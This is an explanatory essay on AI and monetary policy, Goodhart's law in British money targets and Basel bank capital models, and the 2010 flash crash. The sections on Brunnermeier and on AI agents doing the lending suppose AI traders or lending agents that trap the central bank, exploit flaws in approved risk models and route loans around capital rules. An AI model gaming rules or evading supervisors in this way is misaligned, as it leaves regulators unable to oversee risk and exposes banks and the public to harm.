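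This helps explain the pattern that the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes. Capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024, and forecasters expect it to approach $1 trillion by 2027. Yet total US private investment, about $5.5 trillion, has stayed roughly flat as a share of national income since 2018 because housing investment has fallen. High interest rates are one reason for that fall. Data centres may also have crowded out some housing directly by competing for funds and raising construction costs.

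Warsh described a similar situation in his August speech, *In Our Time* (2026). Business investment in equipment and intangible assets had grown by about 9% in a year, and he thought AI probably accounted for more than half of the growth in capital spending. Housing and farming were under strain, while credit markets showed "few signs of policy restraint." The Fed was therefore restraining some borrowers but having little effect on those responsible for the boom.

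By October, though, Warsh could point to wider credit spreads on some assets, which meant lenders were demanding more interest from riskier borrowers. Estrada interprets this as investors becoming choosier about which AI projects to finance. Lenzu gives a reason to expect them to become choosier still. Until recently the big technology companies paid for data centres out of their own profits, but by late 2025 they were moving rapidly towards bonds, private credit and other debt. A central bank can more easily influence a company that has to borrow for its next data centre than one with $100 billion in cash.

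### Can the Fed slow the boom without slowing adoption?

Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, economists at the St. Louis and Dallas Feds, model the arrival of a new technology in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (2026). The technology raises the productivity that firms could reach, but firms get little of the benefit until they have built up intangible capital, for example by training staff and reorganising the work. Employees who are training each other serve fewer customers, so measured productivity dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

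In the model, workers spend all their after-tax income, while capitalists own the firms and can save. Prices and wages adjust slowly, which is why interest rates can affect output. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan set the amount of intangible capital to match American data for 2010 to 2019. They estimated most of the remaining behaviour, including how the Fed reacts to inflation, from eleven quarterly series covering 1984 to 2019.

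They then simulated a permanent 1% rise in potential productivity. If the Fed follows its usual rule, investment in intangible capital rises by about 7%, measured productivity falls by about 0.4%, and people work 1.4% more hours. Workers spend their extra wages before the technology has delivered many extra goods, so inflation rises. If the Fed instead reacts aggressively to inflation, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less and hours rise by only 0.6%. Firms build almost the same amount of intangible capital in both cases. The results are similar when the technology replaces labour instead of raising overall productivity.

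This means a central bank can keep inflation low without delaying the benefits of AI, but the interest rate is a poor tool for slowing automation.

However, the finding that adoption barely responds depends heavily on Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's assumption that the technology and the intangible capital are almost impossible to substitute for each other. For example, a firm with ten new machines needs ten trained operators, because an eleventh would have nothing to do and a missing one would leave a machine idle. Under this assumption, somewhat more expensive loans change very little. If firms could get most of the benefit from a cheaper, hastier reorganisation, they would presumably cut back more when rates rose.

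Their evidence from loans is suggestive. Using regulatory data from large American banks, they compared firms in industries that supply the AI buildout, such as computing hardware and digital services, with other borrowers at the same bank. From the start of 2023, credit for investment grew about 6% more for the AI suppliers, even though the interest rates on their loans rose by 0.4 percentage points more. When a price and the quantity sold both rise, demand has usually increased, so the AI suppliers evidently wanted to borrow more and were willing to pay higher rates.

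But this doesn't tell us how much the Fed's policy slowed them, since both groups faced the same policy rate. The suppliers might have borrowed 10% more than the others if interest rates had been lower. The loans also went to industries that sell AI equipment and services, whereas the model is about firms that reorganise to use AI. For example, a chipmaker may keep borrowing at 7% while a hospital puts off retraining its billing department.

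Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also consider a boom based on false news. Firms hear that a better technology will arrive in a year and start preparing, but it never comes. They then have more intangible capital than they can use, so they cut investment and hire fewer people, and workers spend less. Output falls below where it would have been without the false news, and inflation drops below target. The Fed could lower rates to soften such a slump, but it would have had trouble preventing the overinvestment if interest rates have as little influence on adoption as the model implies.

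### One rate for every industry

Suppose households spend half their money on office services, such as accounting and legal work, and half on restaurants and other services that AI hardly affects. AI lets offices do the same work with 5% fewer staff, and wages do not fall. To get those workers rehired in offices, the central bank has to increase demand for office services by about 5%. It can only do this by increasing total spending, and half of the extra money goes to restaurants and the other services, which are already fully staffed, so they raise their prices.

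*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), by three Bank of Canada economists, models this problem for AI that makes workers more productive at their existing tasks and for AI that takes tasks away from them. In both cases, employment falls in the industry that adopts AI, and restoring it causes inflation elsewhere. When the two kinds of AI have the same effect on output, the central bank in the model has to cut its rate by 1.48 percentage points if AI makes workers more productive and by 3.34 points if it takes away their tasks. These numbers depend on how large a change the economists chose to study, but a cut of 3.34 points would have used up most of the room the Fed had to lower rates in October 2026.

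The central bank may also fail to see the problem. In a model by Brault and colleagues, when AI makes office workers more productive, office services get cheaper while restaurant meals get more expensive. If the industry using AI is large enough, average inflation can be zero, and Brault and colleagues warn that a central bank that watches only this average will underestimate the disruption. When AI replaces workers, prices rise in both industries, so average inflation is a better guide to the disruption.

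Interest rates may have some influence on the pace of automation. Brault and colleagues cite a model by Fueki and others (2023) in which lower rates raise wages, and higher wages give firms a reason to automate. By the same logic, a central bank could slow automation by raising rates, but this would be a poor way to protect workers, because it would work by weakening the job market until wages were low enough for firms to keep them. The bank also couldn't use rates to make hospitals automate their billing before law firms replace their junior staff, or to give people who lose their jobs a share of the profits. Governments would need taxes, subsidies or rules aimed at particular firms to do that.

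### The "AI slump"

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan expect demand to be too high in the early years of AI, but Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf show in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) how it could be too low.

In their model, workers spend all their income and the owners of capital save part of theirs. Let J be the share of tasks that machines do. Workers then receive a share 1 − J of output, and total output Y has to equal what the two groups spend:

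Y = (1 − J)·Y + D

where D is what the owners spend on consumption and investment. Rearranging gives Y = D/J. If machines do 40% of tasks and the owners spend 40, output is 100, of which workers earn 60. If machines take over another 5% of tasks and the owners still spend 40, output falls to 40/0.45, or about 89, and workers earn only 49. The economy could produce more than before, but nobody buys the extra output. Each firm that automated was trying to raise its own profits, and took no account of the customers it was removing from everyone else. Weak sales also discourage investment, so D may fall too.

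For output to stay at 100, the owners have to spend 45. Lower interest rates encourage them to spend, and Fornaro and Wolf find that a central bank which keeps everyone employed can turn the slump into a boom. But the central bank faces two difficulties. In the early years, firms will keep all their workers only if real wages fall, and since money wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise instead. The economy then has fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time. Later, workers' weak spending may call for an interest rate below zero, which central banks have limited ability to set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts, which make workers cheaper to employ while supporting their incomes. They say they are not predicting a slump.

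The two models disagree mainly about what happens first. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, firms have to hire and invest before they can automate, and the resulting boom outweighs the loss of workers' spending. By the summer of 2026, the American economy looked more like their model. Warsh reported in August that inflation over the past year was 3.7%, against a target of 2%, while unemployment was 4.1% and new claims for unemployment benefit were near their lowest in decades. But this is weak evidence for the model, because the war with Iran had also raised energy prices. A slump of the kind Fornaro and Wolf describe could still follow when the investment boom ends.

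Lenzu argues that a central bank could face rising costs and a fragile financial system at the same time if the disruption of adopting AI temporarily lowers productivity while investors bid up AI shares in anticipation of profits. Raising rates would reduce inflation but might set off a crash, while cutting them would support the markets but add to inflation. He calls this an AI-specific stagflation risk and thinks the interest rate alone is poorly suited to addressing it.

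Cook made a similar point about jobs in February 2026, warning that the Fed may be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI "without also increasing inflationary pressure." She suggested that education and workforce policies could target the problem better. She saw early signs of such unemployment in lower demand for programmers and higher joblessness among recent graduates. Fortune (2026) reports that Warsh told Congress in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far. The overall figures support him, but displacement confined to a few occupations would probably be slow to show up in them. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, raised a different concern, saying that it would be risky to count on future productivity growth to solve today's inflation, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

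### Brunnermeier and asymmetric understanding

In all of these models, the central bank knows roughly how people and firms will respond. Markus Brunnermeier asks what happens if it doesn't, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Fed's annual Jackson Hole symposium. He calls his policy ideas speculative and believes AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh its dangers, but he describes an adverse scenario that he thinks central banks should prepare for.

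Economists have long studied asymmetric information. A man selling a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer doesn't, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to inspect it. Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding is a deeper gap, in which one side can reliably predict what the other will do, but the other lacks the concepts to understand how the first decides, so even its best account of the first is systematically wrong.

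His example is the 2016 match of the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, and only later saw how strong it was. Once they had worked out why, the asymmetry was gone. The case also shows that a system has to understand something itself to have this advantage. A trading program that behaves erratically for no good reason doesn't have it, even though the program is hard to predict.

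Monetary policy depends on the Fed and investors understanding each other. The Fed tells investors how it is likely to respond to events, and they combine this with what they know to set long-term yields. Sometimes yields move so far in anticipation that the Fed barely has to act. The Fed, in turn, learns from bond prices what investors know about the economy. This already goes wrong at times because the prices also reflect investors' guesses about the Fed, a problem economists call the hall of mirrors. To correct for those guesses, the Fed needs to know how traders interpret what it says. Brunnermeier argues that it would lose this knowledge if AI agents did most of the trading. The agents, however, could train on every speech and set of minutes the Fed has published.

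Investors can also limit the Fed's ability to raise interest rates. A fund might own $100 million of bonds, having put in $5 million of its own money and borrowed the rest. Because the Fed is predictable, the fund expects yields to move by only a quarter of a point at a time, and it can survive the $1.25 million loss that such a rise would cause. A sudden rise of one point would cut the bonds' value by 5%, or $5 million, and wipe the fund out. If enough funds make the same bet, the Fed can't raise rates quickly without setting off a financial crisis, and it may tolerate inflation instead. Brunnermeier calls this financial dominance. It can happen without AI, but he fears that AI traders could find such positions deliberately, and perhaps coordinate on them without communicating, while the central bank realised only afterwards that it had been trapped. These traders could also structure their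 investments and debts so that the Fed had to rescue them with emergency loans.

His claim that the Lucas critique "bites twice" follows from the same gap. He expects AI agents to adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people do, so relationships in past data should break down sooner. Economists usually respond by modelling people's goals and constraints, which they hope will stay the same when policy changes. An AI agent's goals and constraints are hard to identify from its millions or billions of learned numbers, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or more training, so economists would lose this remedy as well as the old equations.

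The first half of this is less certain than the second. Shi's agents hardly responded when cash began to lose value quickly, which shows that software doesn't always adapt fast. Central banks could also run copies of a trading agent through thousands of hypothetical rate decisions and record what they do, which has never been possible with households. Brunnermeier accepts that such tests are useful but worries that results from one policy regime or one version of the model may not carry over to the next.

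### Four changes for central banks

If the adverse scenario arrives, Brunnermeier recommends that central banks reverse several trends of recent decades. He would replace finely tuned rules with strict, blunt ones, because a cleverer opponent can exploit every fine distinction. Such rules treat good and bad risks alike, and he calls this a retreat.

He also sees a case for central bankers to say less, because being predictable helps traders build positions like the fund's. But he doubts that ordinary vagueness would work, since AI agents could infer the hidden rule from the bank's past behaviour. He expects uncertainty to survive only if it comes from real randomness, within limits the bank announces in advance. He also considers having the bank hold separate press conferences for people and machines, but concludes that this would only partly help.

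A central bank could also bypass the markets by trading bonds of every maturity itself, steering bank lending directly, or paying interest on digital money that the public holds with it. Central banks in poorer countries with thin bond markets already rely on direct tools such as credit ceilings. These methods would give the state a much bigger role in finance, and Brunnermeier admits that large bond holdings can themselves give traders something to attack. Still, even a rarely used alternative would weaken the threat that markets will collapse if the bank raises rates.

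Finally, supervisors could work with AI companies on the models that banks and funds use. Brunnermeier suggests designing trading agents to treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want. This would give them a reason to defer to human oversight that an agent certain of its goal would lack.

The history of inflation is a reason to doubt the proposal for secrecy. A central bank can bring inflation down with less unemployment when people believe its promise to do so, and they have to hear the promise to believe it. A bank could perhaps be clear about its inflation target and vague about its next interest rate decision. Warsh is attempting something like this, although his reasons have little to do with AI. He calls the 2% target firm and fixed, but wants to give much less guidance about future interest rates, partly because of the hall of mirrors and partly because he thinks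 early commitments stop the Fed from changing course.

### Rajan's reply

Raghuram Rajan, a Chicago economist who once headed India's central bank, responded at the symposium. In his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asked whether the contest is between humans and AI, or between humans with AI on both sides. Brunnermeier had partly anticipated this, writing that traders would keep an advantage even if the central bank used AI, because AI tools make the central bank easier to understand while the AI agents trading in the market remain opaque to it. Rajan's question still matters, because a central bank with models as good as the funds' might learn to predict the agents without being able to explain them.

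Rajan also asked whether humans are any easier to explain, or any better aligned with the people they work for. A bank that lends to a hedge fund can't see how the manager thinks, so it asks for collateral and requires the fund to put up some of its own money. Regulators deal with conflicting motives by supervising firms and making the owners bear losses. They deal with traders who are cleverer than everyone else by limiting their size and borrowing and by encouraging competition. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the trader's reasoning. If the fund in the earlier example had to put up $20 million for its $100 million of bonds, a one-point rise in yields would cost it a quarter of its capital, and the Fed could raise rates without ruining it.

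Rajan suspected that the larger danger is many AI systems doing the same thing at once, as happened in 1987, when programs designed to protect portfolios from losses all sold into a falling market. As a light-hearted test, he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, and got three noticeably different poems. This is weak evidence of how the same models would trade in a panic. Both economists cite more relevant research by Anand and colleagues, which, according to Brunnermeier, found that simple trial-and-error trading programs coordinate more than language models do. Rajan also suggested, more hopefully, that AI traders might keep buying when people panic. He thought Brunnermeier's proposed policy changes needed more experience and debate first.

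On present evidence, Rajan's caution seems right, because Brunnermeier shows how a central bank could be outmaneuvered but gives no example of an AI system doing it. They disagree less about remedies than about the diagnosis. A cap on borrowing, though blunt, protects the Fed's freedom to raise rates whether a person or a machine makes the fund's bets. But regulators have to be able to measure what the fund owes, and financial firms have long moved debt to places where the rules don't count it.

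## Bank capital rules and the banks that adapt to them

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he coined his law, half as a joke, at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He had seen the collapse of a regular relationship between the amount of money in Britain and incomes, prices and interest rates.

### British money targets

In 1972 Lionel Price, an economist at the Bank of England, judged that equations fitted to 1960s data on broad money, which is mostly notes, coins and bank deposits, were accurate enough to guide policy. But in September 1971 the Bank had removed the ceilings on bank lending, and the biggest banks had given up the cartel through which they agreed interest rates. Hacche's 1974 paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested an equation fitted to data from before these changes on the ten quarters after them. Broad money grew faster than predicted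 in nine of those quarters, and in eight the gap was more than twice the equation's usual error.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that the equations had left out the gap between the interest rates banks charged borrowers and those they paid depositors. Under the cartel, this gap had stayed the same for the whole period of the data, so the estimates could not show that it mattered. After the reform, banks competed for deposits, and the gap shrank and at times reversed. A company that could borrow £1 million at 10% and deposit it elsewhere at 11% made £10,000 a year and added £1 million to the money supply. By mid-1973, broad money was growing at almost 30% a year.

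This example fits Goodhart's law only imperfectly, because the equation failed after the Bank of England removed controls, and Britain had no published money target until 1976. The next episode fits better. In November 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates, and Goodhart designed a scheme that bankers called the corset. If a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate, it had to hold part of the excess at the Bank without earning interest. The share rose from 5% for a small excess to 50% for a large one.

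The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, published in 1982, describes how banks got round this. Instead of taking a deposit and lending it to a company, a bank could guarantee the company's IOU, which the company then sold to the would-be depositor. The company still got its money and the saver had a safe asset, but nothing appeared on the bank's books. Savers outside the banks held about £150 million of these IOUs in early 1978 and nearly £2.7 billion in mid-1980. Some banks also persuaded customers to borrow from a different bank over the monthly reporting day. When banks expected the corset to return, they took in extra deposits first to raise the level from which the Bank would measure their growth. The government abolished the corset in June 1980, and within about a month the deposits it had restrained rose by 14%.

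The Bank thought such a control could still work for a while because new markets cost money to set up and people need time to learn to use them. It suggested that direct controls might have to change every few years to stay effective.

From 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government relied on targets for broad money to bring inflation down. The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture from 1986, reports that Britain had met only two of the last six annual targets, and one of those only after the government raised the target range. Before 1980, broad money had usually grown more slowly than national spending, but since then it had grown about 4% a year faster. Banks had started to compete for mortgages and were paying more interest on deposits, which encouraged people to keep their savings there. Between May 1979 and March 1986 broad money grew by 123%, according to Hansard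 (1986), the record of Parliament. Yet inflation had fallen from over 20% to about 3%. The government dropped the target in 1987.

Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, thought the relationship had survived. He found that an equation for 1964 to 1985 held up well once it included the interest rate on new high-interest cheque accounts. If he was right, economists in both decades had overlooked the interest banks paid depositors. His finding would have been little help to a minister setting a target in 1980, because banks had not yet introduced the accounts.

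### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. If a bank lends 100, using 8 of capital and 92 of deposits, it can lose 8 before its depositors lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because a profit of 1 is a 12.5% return on 8 but a 25% return on 4. They can also expect the government to protect depositors if the bank can't repay them. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

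In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from rich countries, agreed on the first international minimum for bank capital, known as Basel I. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, which they calculated by multiplying the value of each asset by one of five weights, from 0 to 100%. Almost every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a loan to a struggling restaurant required as much capital as one to a profitable supermarket chain. The restaurant paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it.

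Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix this. Large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. A loan of 100 requires 8 of capital at a risk weight of 100%, 4 at 50% and 1.6 at 20%. A leverage ratio compares capital with total assets instead. If the minimum is 3%, the same loan requires 3 of capital whatever its risk weight. For a bank subject to both rules, the leverage ratio is stricter when the bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%.

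Required capital rises fastest with the estimated chance of default when that chance is low. A company with an estimated 0.38% chance of default gets a risk weight of about 65%, so the bank must hold 5.2 of capital on a loan of 100. At 0.54%, the weight is 76% and the capital is 6.1. A bank can therefore hold 0.9 less capital by lowering its estimate by 0.16 percentage points, and it may take years of defaults to show that the estimate was wrong.

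### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks took advantage of this. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, only 45 adopted the models, but those 45 banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, which took several years. In the meantime, a bank's own estimates determined the capital it needed for some of its loans but not for others, and it reported a chance of default for both.

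This let Behn and colleagues compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, when only one bank's required capital depended on its own estimate of the chance that the company would default. Both banks were assessing the same company, so their estimates should have been similar. The bank whose required capital depended on its estimate reported a chance of default 22 to 29% lower than the other bank did.

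From 2008 to 2012, the banks' average estimate of the default rate for loans under the models was 1.8%, but between 2.1 and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. For their other loans, the banks' estimates were about right or slightly too pessimistic. Both groups of loans went through the same recession, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap was widest among the quarter of loans that looked safest. Banks estimated that 0.06% of these would default on average, but 0.53% did. At the actual default rate, the formula would have required capital equal to 6.1% of unsecured lending, but the banks needed only 1.9%. Behn and colleagues estimate that the capital requirement for all the loans under the models was €34.7 billion too low, and that correcting it would have raised the requirement by 76%.

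The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on them, compared with 7.9% on the others, although Behn and colleagues could estimate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. When banks lent to the same company, those with the least spare capital reported the lowest chance that it would default.

But some of the gap could have arisen without anyone deliberately lowering an estimate. The errors came mainly from new lending, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system. Suppose three banks assess a company whose true chance of default is 0.4%, and their models, without manipulation, produce estimates of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The supervisor then receives only the estimate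 of 0.2%. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened but think deliberate optimisation is the more natural explanation, though the banks had too little capital either way.

The rules also helped the banks that used models to expand their lending, by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard weights. Other differences between large and small banks could explain part of that gap, but within the banks that used models, lending also grew about 8% more in the portfolios that had switched to them than in those that had not. Supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined hundreds of models one by one and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

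### Simple measures and bank failures

If banks can manipulate complicated measures, a simpler one might predict failure better. In the Bank of England speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets before the financial crisis. During the crisis, 37 failed or needed government help. Their leverage ratios beforehand had been 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, than those of the survivors, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

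Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio helped to predict which banks would fail, and the leverage ratio did not. This may be because small banks' risks are easier to measure. But Haldane and Madouros also point out that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio lost its value as a warning because regulators enforced it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

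Later research is also mixed. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios were useful for smaller ones. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor under some rules. The case for the simpler leverage ratio is therefore strongest for the largest banks, which have the most complicated models.

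Haldane and Madouros also argued that simple rules can work better even when nobody games the complex ones. A large bank could have thousands of numbers to estimate for its models, typically from 20 to 30 years of data, barely enough to include one crisis. A complex model fitted to so little data captures accidents of the past as if they were lasting patterns. To illustrate this, they fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of 100 small American banks. Its predictions of failures among other banks were less accurate than the assumption that every bank was equally likely to fail. Even with samples of 1,000, the model did worse than a single indicator of how much cash and easily sold assets a bank held.

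### What a blunt rule costs

A leverage ratio adds the most cost to a bank's safest business. Suppose capital costs a bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits. If a mortgage has a risk weight of 20%, a 3% leverage ratio raises the capital it needs from 1.6% of the loan to 3%. This adds about 0.11 percentage points to the cost of the loan, which few homebuyers would notice. But the bank may also lend overnight against government bonds, at a margin of 0.1 percentage points. These loans have a risk weight close to zero, so they would otherwise need almost no capital. Holding 3% against them costs 0.24 percentage points, which is more than the margin, so the bank loses money on every loan.

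Higher capital requirements can also reduce overall lending. Behn and colleagues cite British evidence that raising a bank's requirement by one percentage point lowered its loan growth by about 7 percentage points, although other studies find smaller effects.

The leverage ratio requires the same capital for government bonds paying 4% as for risky loans paying 9%, so a bank constrained by it can earn more by taking more risk. In 2017 Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found that European banks with low leverage ratios moved towards riskier assets after regulators announced the new rule. The shift was modest, and the extra capital the banks raised more than offset the added risk. Haldane and Madouros recommended giving the leverage ratio equal standing with the risk-weighted ratio, so that a bank that buys riskier assets to profit from the leverage ratio needs more capital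 under the risk-weighted one.

Banks can also shrink temporarily for the reporting date. European banks used to report their leverage ratio as it stood at the end of each quarter, much as British banks under the corset had reported on a monthly date. The economist Benjamin Munyan estimated in 2015 that foreign banks pulled about $170 billion out of an American market for short-term loans at each quarter-end and came back soon afterwards. American banks had less to gain from this because their rule used daily averages, a simple fix that keeps the rule blunt.

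Lending that moves outside banks is harder to deal with. Between 2007 and 2015, the share of new American mortgages that came from nonbank lenders nearly doubled. Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of this growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology. Moving lending outside banks isn't always bad for stability. For example, investors who can't withdraw their money from a fund for ten years can't start a run on it. But some of the risk returns to banks through their loans to nonbank lenders, which exceeded $1 trillion in the United States by 2025. Any requirement strict enough to matter gives lenders and borrowers a reason to avoid it, so this is an argument for wider coverage more than for complicated rules.

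### The rules in 2026

Regulators still allow the models but have limited how much they can lower a bank's capital requirement. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The European Union began phasing in this floor in 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. The United States has a stricter floor, because a 2010 law stops large banks from using models to go below the standard requirement.

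For a portfolio of company loans with a standard weight of 100%, the 72.5% floor means at least 5.8 of capital per 100 of loans. That is close to the 6.1 that Behn and colleagues calculated for the safest-looking German loans. But until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a weight of 65% for unrated companies when calculating the floor, if the bank itself estimates the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5%. This lowers the floor to about 3.8. Almost none of the companies in the German study had a rating, so for such loans the floor partly depends on the same bank estimates it is meant to guard against.

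The international leverage ratio is still 3%, with an addition for the largest banks. Haldane and Madouros calculated that large banks would have needed more than 7% to get through the financial crisis without failures. The United States has relaxed its version. The biggest American banking groups used to need 5%, but since April 2026 they have needed 3% plus half of the capital surcharge set for their importance to the financial system. A group with a 2% surcharge now needs 4%. Regulators argued that the old rule had become the tightest limit on some banks and discouraged them from trading government bonds.

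### When AI agents do the lending

An AI agent in charge of a bank's lending could reproduce the German result without putting a false number in the bank's reports to its supervisor. Suppose the agent aims to earn as much as possible on the bank's capital, and the bank's approved model gives two companies the same 0.2% chance of default. One will pay 4% interest and the other 5%. Both loans require the same capital, so the agent chooses the second company, which probably pays more because other lenders have noticed a risk that the model misses. A loan officer might do the same with a few dozen clients, but an agent could search every company in the country for the model's mistakes. Companies' own agents could also ask every bank for a quote, sending each loan to the bank whose model estimates the lowest risk.

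Agents could also shorten the delay that made the corset partly effective. British companies needed time to learn about the new IOUs and find buyers for them. Agents could look for a way around a rule on the day it appeared, although they would still need other parties willing to sign the contracts. If the same agent managed a bank's loans and those of an investment fund, it could place each loan wherever the rules required less capital. To prevent this, regulators would have to count the loans that a bank arranges or guarantees as well as those on its own books.

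Against such agents, a leverage ratio fits Brunnermeier's call for blunt rules. Like the limits on borrowing that Rajan described, it doesn't require supervisors to understand the agent's reasoning. It also needs little fine-tuning, which matters because if 30 years of data are too few to set thousands of risk weights, a few months of experience with a new AI model are certainly too few, and a finely tuned rule might stop being the best one when the next model comes out. But a leverage ratio limits only a bank's total assets relative to its capital. The agent could still fill the balance sheet with the riskiest loans it could find, so supervisors would also need some measure of risk.

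Supervisors could get better information about borrowers' risk than they had in Germany. The German central bank already held banks' risk estimates and records of defaults, and AI would make it practical to compare every bank's estimates for the same company each week. Supervisors could also collect the interest rates banks charge. A bank gains from telling its supervisor that a borrower is safe, but it loses money if it charges a risky borrower too little, so the interest rate is the more reliable signal. It would probably stay reliable only if supervisors used it just to decide which banks to investigate. If they used it to set capital requirements, a bank's AI agent could lower the interest rate and charge the borrower a fee instead.

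## The flash crash of May 2010 and trading halts

Loans go bad over months or years, so a bank supervisor who spots a suspicious estimate usually has time to investigate. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty. No regulator could have acted in that time. A computer at a Chicago exchange halted trading in one contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed.

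### Feedback and delay

Falling prices attract bargain hunters, whose buying slows the fall. This is a damping feedback loop, in which an outcome weakens its own cause. Falling prices can also trigger stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. That selling lowers the price further, so this loop is amplifying. Suppose each 1% fall triggers enough automatic selling to lower the price another 0.5%. An initial 1% fall then leads to further falls of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If each 1% fall triggers another 0.9%, the total is 10%. If it triggers another 1% or more, the price keeps falling until the stop orders run out or new buyers appear.

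A damping loop can also go wrong if it acts on old information. Suppose a storm leaves a reservoir 10 cm above its target level. Every hour, the keeper releases or adds enough water to close 80% of the gap her gauge shows. With an up-to-date gauge, the gap shrinks to 2 cm after one hour and 0.4 cm after two. If her readings are two hours old, she sees nothing wrong at first, then keeps releasing water after the level has fallen too low. The level is 15.6 cm below target after six hours and 21.5 cm above it after ten, and the swings keep growing. If she corrects only 30% of the gap she sees, the level falls no more than 2.6 cm below target and then settles.

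In general, if the keeper corrects a fraction k of the error from d periods ago, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d)

where e is the error. The level settles only if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one period, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two. The general limit is 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)). An authority that acts every month on figures a year old can therefore correct only about an eighth of the error each month without making things worse.

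The problem is harder if the error also grows on its own. If it grows by a fraction g each period and the delay is one period, k has to be between g and 1. Once the error doubles every period, no value of k works. The authority then has to get its information sooner or slow the growth, and a trading halt slows it by pausing trades.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or insure against a fall in it. Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%, and the value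 of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, when the company had also taken price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

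The 9% rule created a feedback loop in which the program's own sales could make it sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program tried to sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed those contracts among themselves and volume doubled, it tried to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared.

Fast trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 futures contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

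By 2:45 the fast firms were mostly trading contracts with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting orders to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer halted trading, as it was programmed to do when waiting stop orders would have pushed the price more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, at once. The exchange held those orders, so it could detect the next step of the fall before it happened. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but none could be filled. Trading then reopened with an auction, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

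The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes while prices rose. The market absorbed these later sales at more than twice the earlier pace because buyers had come back.

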